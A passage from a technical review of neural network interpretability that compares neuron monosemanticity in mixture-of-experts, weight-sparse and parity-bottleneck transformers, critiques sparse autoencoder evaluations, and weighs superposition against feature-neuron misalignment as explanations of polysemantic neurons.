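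The mixture-of-experts models did better than the dense models on almost every concept. The gap was largest at k = 1, where a single expert neuron often scored close to the best result achieved with any number of neurons. Dense models usually needed several neurons to catch up, and they represented some concepts poorly at every k.

OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses 7 billion. Because the two models have about the same total number of parameters, Herbst and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse routing rather than size. However, the comparison does not control for the number of MLP neurons, which is about 1.05 million in OLMoE and 350,000 in OLMo-7B.

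Among the mixtures of experts, Mixtral did worst. It runs two of its eight experts (25%) on each token, compared with 12.5% for OLMoE and about 6% for Qwen3-30B. Herbst and colleagues conclude that neurons become more monosemantic as routing becomes sparser. But Mixtral's experts are also larger, with 14,336 neurons each compared with between 768 and 2,880 in the other five models, and it was the only model the researchers ran at reduced, 8-bit precision.

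### How the comparison favours experts

Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, because they wanted to measure how the expert represents a concept. They acknowledge that the router has already partly sorted the tokens. This filtering changes the scores in two ways.

The router may send an expert mostly positive examples. In a balanced sample, a probe that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, the same probe scores 0.95. Herbst and colleagues balanced their samples before applying the filter but do not describe rebalancing them afterwards. Some of the near-perfect scores at k = 1 could therefore reflect which tokens the router sent to the expert more than what the neuron encodes.

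The filter also excludes tokens with the concept that were routed to other experts. Suppose an expert receives 30% of the tokens with a concept, and one of its neurons identifies all of them without error. The neuron's F1 is 1 on the tokens the expert receives, but over the whole text its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.46. The neuron may still be monosemantic, but it represents only part of the concept, and a dense neuron that behaved the same way would score 0.46.

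The search for the best result also covers many more candidates in a mixture of experts. At k = 1, the method picks the neuron in each dense layer or expert whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a probe on it. Each concept therefore gets one attempt per layer in a dense model and one per expert in a mixture of experts.

| Model | MLP neurons | Single-neuron probes per concept |
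|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 352,256 | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 350,208 | 36 |
| Mixtral | 3,670,016 | 256 |
| OLMoE | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4,718,592 | 6,144 |

The best of 1,024 attempts will tend to score higher than the best of 32 even if the neurons are equally good. Small samples make this worse because scores on few tokens vary more by chance, and the search keeps the highest. If the router spread tokens evenly, each OLMoE expert would receive about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving 156 for testing, and each Qwen3-30B expert would have 78 for testing.

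Mixtral has more neurons than OLMoE but the fewest attempts of the six mixture-of-experts models. Its low ranking could therefore be due to the other models' sparser routing or to the wider search they received.

A fairer test would divide each dense layer into 64 random groups of neurons and probe every group. It would also include the tokens not routed to an expert, counting that expert's neurons as zero on them, and would choose the best neuron using different tokens from those used for the final score. The lead at k = 1 might well remain after these changes, since it appeared in nearly every comparison, but its current size is a poor measure of how much routing reduces polysemanticity.

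### What a whole expert responds to

Herbst and colleagues expect a whole expert to have a coherent role, because its neurons are relatively monosemantic and the router sends it only related tokens. They had a language model describe each expert from the text on which that expert contributed most to the residual stream. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 when another language model used them to recognise new examples. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and one in Qwen3-30B handles the administrative geography of Iran.

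These descriptions are based only on an expert's strongest contributions, a weakness that also made Elhage and colleagues lose confidence in their ratings of SoLU neurons. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined the routing itself and reached a different conclusion. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE. The average would be close to 1 if each expert specialised in one subject, and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random.

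Experts seem to handle collections of loosely related topics. Lasy and colleagues suggest that, as in superposition, unrelated features can share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together. Training may also force some of the mixing, because developers usually add a penalty that makes the router use all the experts about equally. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

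Ye and colleagues also find that single experts are polysemantic, but that the sequence of experts a token passes through is not. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that took the same path through nine middle layers had similar meanings, even across languages. "Overseas", for example, shared a path with its Chinese equivalents. But with 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, counting only the top choice in each layer, so unrelated tokens should share a path far less often than they share an expert.

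An expert that receives mixed inputs could still have monosemantic neurons, because different neurons among its 1,024 could respond to different topics. But the evidence suggests that if expert neurons are monosemantic, it is not simply because each expert receives only one kind of input.

### Adding sparsity inside the experts

Yang and colleagues designed a mixture of experts, MoE-X, to have more interpretable neurons. They used ReLU in the experts, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and changed the router so that it tends to select experts in which few neurons will be active.

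To avoid running every expert, the router uses the weights to estimate the share of each expert's neurons that would be active. It treats the inputs to an expert's neurons as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the expected share is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The estimate is 50% if μ is zero and about 16% if μ is −σ. The router then selects the experts with the lowest estimates.

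The researchers trained small models on 16 million chess games written as text. In chess, the features to look for are known in advance: whether each of the 12 kinds of piece is on each of the 64 squares. The coverage score is the F1 score of the best neuron for each feature, averaged over all features. The reconstruction score measures how well the board can be rebuilt using only neurons that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a feature. All the models in the table use about the same number of parameters per token.

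| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X had the best scores and a slightly lower loss than the dense models. SoLU did worse than GeLU on both measures, so the advantage Elhage and colleagues found for SoLU in human ratings of strong activations did not carry over to known chess features.

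Most of MoE-X's improvement over the standard mixture of experts came from ReLU. ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from 4,091 to 166 and on its own raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router added only another 0.011. ReLU did not help the dense model, though, so fewer active neurons do not guarantee better scores.

The experiment favours MoE-X over the dense models in two ways. The best detector for each feature can come from any of 16,384 neurons in MoE-X, compared with 4,096 in the dense models. MoE-X also began with weights from a trained dense model, so it had more training in total. When Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, lower than the 0.674 for a dense model trained for longer. Its coverage was still slightly higher, at 0.398 compared with 0.377. Yang and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair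 to MoE-X because each expert trains on only a quarter of the tokens.

On web text, the small version of MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for a standard mixture of experts and 22.8 for a dense model with fewer active parameters. In a detection test that sampled evenly from weak and strong activations, its neurons were about as easy to describe as sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2. The even sampling avoids the main flaw of the SoLU ratings, and the result is probably the best evidence that routing combined with sparse activations produces readable neurons in a model of ordinary text.

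### Experts with a single neuron

Schug shrank each expert to one neuron and removed its activation function. For a token's vector z, the layer computes

Σᵢ gᵢ · wᵢᵒᵘᵗ (wᵢⁱⁿ · z)

where wᵢⁱⁿ and wᵢᵒᵘᵗ are the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and gᵢ is its score from the router. The sum covers only the eight neurons with the highest scores. (The full layer adds up several such groups.) To avoid scoring every neuron separately, the router computes two short lists of scores and gives each neuron the sum of one score from each list. Two lists of 1,000 are enough for a million neurons.

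Adding a nonlinearity back made the models worse. At 1.2 billion parameters, the linear version had a perplexity of 18.2, compared with 20.6 for Swish (another smooth relative of ReLU), 20.8 for GeLU and 21.1 for ReLU. The layer as a whole is still nonlinear because it chooses different neurons for different tokens. This selection can therefore serve the same purpose as thresholds in an ordinary MLP layer, including keeping most weak signals out of the output.

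The interpretability results concern groups of neurons rather than single ones. A four-layer model trained on TinyStories used similar sets of neurons for tokens with similar roles. The sets for characters' names were close to those for pronouns, and the sets for "dog" resembled those for other animals. When Schug gave the model a sentence about one noun but forced it to use the neurons chosen for another, its prediction shifted moderately towards the other noun's adjective. A set of eight polysemantic neurons could produce all of these results, so the results do not show whether a single neuron has one meaning.

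### Experts that write to separate coordinates

Mankash and colleagues tried to make a different part of the model readable. In a standard mixture of experts, every selected expert adds a full vector to the residual stream, so the experts' outputs overlap. In Mankash and colleagues' design, each of 768 experts reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its 768 coordinates. The router selects 38 experts per token.

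They measured the readability of these output coordinates, and not of the hidden neurons inside the experts. A language model described each coordinate from the 20 passages that activated it most and rated how well the description fitted the next 20. To correct for vague descriptions that fit almost anything, they also had it rate a description taken from another coordinate. If r is the score for the right description and q the score for the wrong one,

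specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

For comparison, they applied a random rotation to the same outputs, which keeps all the information but mixes the coordinates.

| Model | Loss | Specificity | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| One coordinate per expert | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

In the dense model and the standard mixture of experts, the coordinates were no more readable than random directions. This agrees with the argument that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Giving each expert its own coordinate creates such a basis, and specificity rose to 0.523, slightly above the 0.489 for sparse autoencoder features from the dense model. The test used only strong activations, so it does not show whether a coordinate has the same meaning when weakly active.

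The separation clearly worsens the loss compared with a standard mixture of experts. The new model did slightly better than the dense one, but its loss was 0.2 nats higher than that of the standard mixture, which had the same number of experts and selected as many per token. Overlapping outputs are evidently useful. They might allow superposition, but an expert that can add any vector to the residual stream is also more flexible than one that can change only a single number. The standard model also had a third more parameters.

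### Less superposition or only cleaner neurons

The studies of language models support the claim that wide, sparse layers have cleaner neurons, but they give weaker evidence that superposition is the reason. Superposition predicts cleaner neurons because routing allows many more neurons for the same compute, and features in different experts don't have to share neurons. But two other explanations predict the same result. Misalignment can mix only the features within one expert, so dividing a layer into experts would limit it, and accidental sharing should become rarer as the number of neurons grows.

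Performance does not distinguish between these explanations either. Under superposition, removing shared neurons should hurt a layer of fixed width, as it did in the toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues. Mixture-of-experts language models outperform dense models because they also gain neurons, and the extra neurons could hide any such loss.

Random routing would be a useful control. A model that assigned tokens to experts at random would have as many neurons as one with a learned router and use as many per token, but each expert would have to handle every feature with its own 1,024 neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these neurons would be about as polysemantic as those of a dense layer with 1,024 neurons. If they still did well on k-sparse probes, the high scores of expert neurons would be due more to the number of experts searched than to what the router learns.

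Researchers could then keep a learned router and vary the size of the experts. As with widening an ordinary layer, if features still shared neurons when an expert had well over enough for all of them, that would suggest the sharing arose by accident rather than from a shortage of neurons.

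## Transformers with most weights set to zero

SoLU, TopK and expert routing all limit which neurons are active together. Even if every neuron in such a layer had a single meaning, each could have thousands of connections, so following a computation through the network would still be hard. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they describe transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. These models use far fewer connections for simple tasks than dense models, whose weights are almost all nonzero, but they need at least 100 times as much compute to reach the same ability.

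### Training with few connections

The models follow the design of GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the training program keeps a limited number of weights in every matrix, those largest in absolute value, and sets the others to zero. With a limit of two, a matrix containing the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The limit starts at the full number of weights and falls over the first half of the run. A weight set to zero still receives updates, and it stays nonzero if an update makes it large enough to be among those kept.

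The limit is on the number of nonzero weights, so a model can have more neurons without having more nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

Spreading a feature over several neurons uses more of the limited number of nonzero weights. Suppose a neuron needs three incoming weights to detect a feature, and two later neurons use the result. The feature takes five weights on one neuron, but 20 if it is spread over four neurons with the same connections. The limit therefore discourages misalignment between features and neurons, as well as superposition that relies on combinations of neurons. It does less to prevent unrelated features from being grouped on one neuron. If two such features have different inputs and affect different later neurons, grouping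 them takes about as many weights as keeping them apart.

Limiting the number of active neurons has a different effect from setting weights to zero. In *Sparse Transformer*, only eight neurons per layer are active on a token, but each can read from and write to the whole residual stream. In Gao and colleagues' models, a quarter of the neurons can be active, but each has few connections. Leo Gao explains in a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that forcing weights to zero guarantees sparse interactions without "interference weights", which are connections between features that have no useful relation to each other. Some activation sparsity improved the weight-sparse models, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability.

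### Measuring circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes.

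A pruning program learns which nodes to keep and freezes the others at their average activation over the training text. A frozen node still contributes a constant but carries no information about the current input. The program balances the task loss against the number of nodes kept. The usual target is a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The ratio was about the same at other target losses. Removing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the model depends on them.

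### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this task, the string opens with a token that combines a bracket with a double or single quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to these tokens. Neuron 985 is positive on both, so it detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Neuron 460 is positive on the double mark and negative on the single one, so its sign indicates which mark opened the string.

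A later attention head carries this information to the end of the string. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies values mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. In this head, neuron 985 supplies the key and neuron 460 supplies the value. The query is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark, where neuron 985 is active, and copies the sign of neuron 460. A positive sign makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative sign a single quote.

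The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may matter for other kinds of text, so the circuit alone does not show that each neuron has only one meaning. When Gao and colleagues examined the nodes on the full range of training text, some were monosemantic and others were not.

Understanding a circuit can also help researchers predict a model's mistakes. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks in a very long list, which suggests that the model will close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

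### What small circuits leave open

Measuring circuits by their number of edges automatically gives sparse models some advantage. Suppose a circuit has ten neurons and ten points that read from the residual stream. A dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model in which each neuron reads from two of those points has 20. The sparse circuit is easier to follow, but it has the same number of neurons, and they are not necessarily more specific.

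Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using two-layer models trained on short stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori also found that pruning can produce circuits that the full model does not use. In a nonsense task, the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the normal task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

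Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value, which may have made the problem worse. Drori attributes the results to a flaw in the pruning method rather than in weight-sparse training. The results mean that a small circuit can show how a task could be done with a few nodes without showing how the network normally does it.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single MLP weights. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it only elsewhere could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half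 of the text.

On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models passed reliably, as did 9.6% of those from a sparse model of Drori's. The rate was 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another dense model. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine incoming weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, which fits the neuron's apparent meaning.

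Most nonzero weights still had no reliable explanation, partly because the rules described only nearby tokens. The comparison with dense models is also uneven, since a single weight in a dense model usually has an effect so small that it is hard to measure.

### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They consider such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

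Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion otherwise. Irregularly scattered zeros don't fit this method, so the chip either multiplies by all the zeros or uses its slower circuits. Training these models is also difficult in itself and leaves many neurons dead.

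At a fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge a year later.

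### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, small networks that translate between the two models' residual streams before each attention and MLP layer. The training favours translations that let one model process the text up to some layer and the other finish.

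With a bridge, researchers can change a readable node in the sparse model and make the corresponding change in the dense one. Changing the sparse model's signal from a double quotation mark to a single one made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These preliminary results suggest that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark, but they don't show whether this direction overlaps with others.

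A later method, from *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), starts with a trained dense model and replaces each weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices. The coordinates between the two matrices serve as new units for analysis. After conversion and fine-tuning, GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model that was sparse from the start and had the same 26.8 million nonzero weights. The conversion took 20.6 million tokens, while training the sparse model took 2.9 billion.

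The first figure excludes the original training of GPT-2, and both models kept about a third of their weights, far more than one in 1,000. The result still suggests that having a good dense model greatly reduces the training needed to find sparse weights. Yan and colleagues caution that their units are not necessarily monosemantic.

### Parity Bottleneck layers

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, tried to reduce this inefficiency by putting a sparse code inside the network and leaving the weights dense. Their ParityTransformer has a bottleneck before each MLP layer that works like a built-in sparse autoencoder. The MLP layer receives only the bottleneck's output, so it cannot use anything outside the code. A sparse autoencoder added after training, by contrast, may find directions that the model does not use.

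Learning and storing a very large set of directions for every layer would take too much memory, so the model computes most of them from a formula. Each coordinate of a direction is +1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the length of the residual vector. The sign is positive if certain binary digits of the feature's number contain an even number of ones, and negative if they contain an odd number. For example, 6 is 110 in binary, so a coordinate based on the first two digits is positive, while one based on only the first digit is negative. A suitable choice of digits guarantees that no two directions overlap by more than 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.06 for d = 1,024.

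The model also saves time by searching in stages. A three-level version first chooses 16 of the 1,024 coordinates of the residual stream. It then compares the vector with 256 directions linked to each of these, keeps the best 32, and repeats the process to choose another 64. In total, it checks about 13,000 of more than 130,000 directions.

Mack and colleagues trained models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. The next table compares their two-level models with dense models that reached about the same loss.

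| | 203 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, ParityTransformer and dense | 3.158 and 3.135 | 2.808 and 2.828 |
| Training tokens, ParityTransformer and dense | 20 billion and 2.13 billion | 20 billion and 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Total training cost relative to dense | about 14 | about 8 |

This takes much less compute than weight sparsity, and the larger model did slightly better than its dense counterpart on two language tests. But for most of the interpretability tests, Mack and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter version with extra training objectives. That version had a loss of 2.842 and predicted the last word of a passage correctly 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the dense model.

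On SAEBench, simple classifiers detected concepts slightly better from the bottleneck's features (0.802) than from those of two kinds of sparse autoencoder applied to a dense model (0.786 and 0.769). The bottleneck also nearly eliminated absorption, in which a general feature such as "animal" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "dog" is active instead. But its features were harder for a language model to describe (0.796, compared with 0.859 and 0.891). In three other tasks, editing a few of the bottleneck's features changed the model's answer more often than editing the same number of sparse autoencoder features.

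The bottleneck still uses superposition, packing more than 32,000 features into 2,048 dimensions along overlapping directions, which researchers know in advance. It leaves the MLP layer's own neurons unchanged. The tests examine the features in the code, so they don't show whether those neurons are less polysemantic.

### What the cost implies about superposition

Widening the weight-sparse models without adding nonzero weights lowered their loss, as superposition predicts. But a wider model can also arrange the same number of weights in more ways, which makes it more flexible even if the narrower model already had enough neurons for its features.

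The ParityTransformer's relative overhead also fell with size, from about 14 to about 8. This overhead cannot come from removing superposition, because the design retains it. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially since the dense models had different learning-rate schedules.

The factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute for weight-sparse models is a poor measure of how much they lose by giving up superposition. When 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero and the chip multiplies by all of them, almost all of the computation is wasted. Sparse models are also harder to train, which adds to the compute. Comparing how many neurons sparse and dense models need for the same loss would be more informative. A sparse model should need many more neurons than a dense one if superposition explains polysemantic neurons, but about as many if misalignment does, provided that each feature needs only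 a few connections and training can find them.

Misalignment between feature directions and neurons could also explain the smaller circuits. In a dense model, it would spread each feature over many neurons and connections. Weight sparsity would favour aligning each feature with a single neuron, which would shrink the circuits even if the features had never overlapped.

Small circuits do not guarantee monosemantic neurons either. Gao and colleagues report that, especially in harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their models are too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer and sparse autoencoders can have millions. If width is the problem, the remaining superposition should disappear as the models get wider.

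## What neurons look like in unmodified transformers

Experiments with altered networks all use ordinary networks as the baseline, so interpreting the results requires knowing what ordinary neurons are like. After 2023, the main evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which seemed to find thousands of clear features behind a few hundred polysemantic neurons. Research from 2026 weakens that evidence and suggests that ordinary neurons are better units of analysis than most researchers had assumed.

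### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x, computes a longer list of feature activations f, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D has length one and gives the direction of one feature. Training adjusts D, E and the constant vectors b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second keeps most feature activations at zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

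Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from their layer of 512 neurons. They focused on the autoencoder with 4,096 features, which had separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and HTTP requests, among others. These features scored far higher than neurons in the blinded rating, where the median neuron scored 0.

Researchers read this as support for superposition because the hypothesis predicts that activations are sums of a few directions from a list longer than the number of neurons. Recovering 4,096 feature values from 512 neuron activations has infinitely many solutions unless most of the values are zero, so it seemed significant that the method found a sensible one. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak method, an autoencoder, because it is built much like an MLP layer and should have similar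 abilities. A more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

However, the penalty on f can produce extra directions in a layer without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two on/off features, each with its own neuron. When both features are present, the activations are (1, 1). An autoencoder with one direction per feature needs two activations of 1 to reconstruct this vector, for a penalty of 2λ. With a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), it needs only one activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours three directions, even though the layer has only two features.

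Misalignment without superposition could also explain the higher ratings. The neurons would be hard to interpret, and an autoencoder could find the rotated feature directions, so its features would score better than the neurons. Bricken and colleagues took no firm position on whether the features are real components of the model or a convenient description, though they found similar features in different models, which favours the first view.

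### Scores that need little training

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores mean an autoencoder has found a network's own features. They began with artificial data, in which each vector of 100 numbers was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. The autoencoders had the right number of directions and level of sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, which used TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features.

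When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. Sparse autoencoders can therefore recover the features, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that they have done so.

The team then trained autoencoders with 73,728 directions on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. In some, each direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These constrained autoencoders performed almost as well as the unconstrained ones. When a language model used descriptions of the features to predict where they were active, the scores were 0.87 with the constraint and 0.90 without it. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively, for probes for concepts such as sentiment, and 0.73 and 0.72 in a test of editing one fact without disturbing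 others.

A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some other, learned direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. The stricter baseline, with directions fixed at random, fell further behind. It explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder of the same design, and scored about 0.6 rather than 0.73 on the editing test. But in one comparison on the probing test, it matched a trained autoencoder at 0.70.

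Korznikov and colleagues tentatively suggest that the autoencoder may mainly learn to select a few suitable directions from a very large random set. Similar passages produce similar activations, so they would select the same directions. Those directions would then look meaningful, much as random directions in BERT did to Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators. The team describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment of the method itself. It studied the residual stream, so its results don't directly overturn the findings for the 512 neurons. But they do mean that finding interpretable directions is not enough to establish which features a layer represents, or how many.

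### A test with known units

A direct check requires a language model whose true units are known, as they are in the TopK layers of *Sparse Transformer*. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the output of one such layer from that same output. They gave it 8,192 directions with eight active at a time, to match the layer's neurons. They also trained a transcoder of the same size, which learns to imitate the layer's computation by predicting its output from its input.

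For each neuron, the researchers found the learned direction closest to its outgoing weights. The average cosine was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. The closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.24. The autoencoder did better than chance, but its best match typically accounted for only about a fifth of a neuron vector's squared length, compared with half for the transcoder.

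The autoencoder should have had the easier task, because its input is the vector it has to rebuild and the data fitted its assumptions exactly. Its weakness is probably that many different sets of directions can rebuild the same outputs well. A transcoder also has to predict which inputs lead to which outputs, which rules out many of the wrong sets.

The transcoder may also have benefited from resembling the layer it imitated. To check this, the team changed the number of active directions and the rule for choosing them, so that the transcoder no longer worked quite like the layer. It still did better in every case. But this was one small model of children's stories, and a transcoder's directions are an imperfect guide to a layer's units.

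### Tracing circuits through ordinary neurons

If autoencoder features are uncertain units, they should be compared fairly with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model with 458,752 MLP neurons. They studied four kinds of sentence in which the verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are" and "The athlete that the managers like does". For each kind, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 new pairs.

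They measured how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, as the difference m between its scores for the correct and incorrect forms. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the preference of the whole model, m(C) is the preference when every neuron outside the circuit is held at its average activation, and m(∅) is the preference when every neuron is. If these values were 4, 3.8 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.95. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with only the circuit's neurons held at their averages. It should be close to 0, because the neurons outside a complete circuit can't do the task without it.

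About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, so circuits needed about as many neurons as autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they mostly used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of its neurons. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger, as expected, since the output has no privileged basis. The rest of the gap came from the method for estimating each unit's importance. Arora and colleagues replaced the usual method with one that treats every nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor it had on that particular input.

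The comparison used ready-made autoencoders for the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. None had been trained on neuron activations, as the 2023 autoencoder was, so the study doesn't rule out an improvement from such an autoencoder.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, including groups for Texas, for capitals and for the answer "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states, but altering the group for the concept of a state never changed the top answer. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital. These neurons clearly matter, but the other 234 may be much harder to describe.

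### Few neurons per behaviour, many behaviours per neuron

The neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic, because each one can take part in several behaviours. If a model has N neurons and B behaviours that each use k of them, the average neuron takes part in Bk/N behaviours. With 458,752 neurons and 200 per behaviour, this is about four behaviours per neuron if the model has 10,000 behaviours, and about 436 if it has a million.

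In the toy network where five neurons represented ten features, for example, each feature needed only two neurons, but each neuron helped represent four features. The k-sparse probing experiments found a similar case, in which three neurons together detected "social security".

Subject-verb agreement is also a test in which sharing would do little harm. A neuron in the circuit might also respond to Korean text, but no test sentence contains Korean, so no interference would appear. Keeping the other neurons at their averages preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so the circuit mostly has to carry one fact, whether the subject is singular or plural.

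*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives some direct evidence that neurons serve several purposes. It identifies the set of neurons that carries each of 169 concepts, including grammatical constructs such as Try and Lambda. The sets draw heavily on neurons that many of them share. Zeroing a construct's set usually raised the loss on tokens determined by its grammar more than zeroing a random set of the same size did, so the shared neurons seem to contribute to the model's predictions.

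*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weights into parts called channels. Removing the channel that matches an input stops the neuron from firing on that input, while removing another channel has almost no effect. But on the output side, all the channels contribute whenever the neuron fires. The neuron therefore has several distinct triggers, and later layers need information from other neurons to distinguish them. This fits superposition if the other neurons provide that information, and grouping if they don't.

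Small circuits are better evidence against strong misalignment between features and neurons. If a feature's direction were random relative to the 14,336 neurons in one of Llama's layers, it would take about 1,800 neurons to account for even half of its squared length, so a circuit of 200 neurons across the whole model could hardly work. Small circuits are also evidence against superposition in which every feature is spread thinly over most of a layer, but not against superposition in which features share small groups of neurons.

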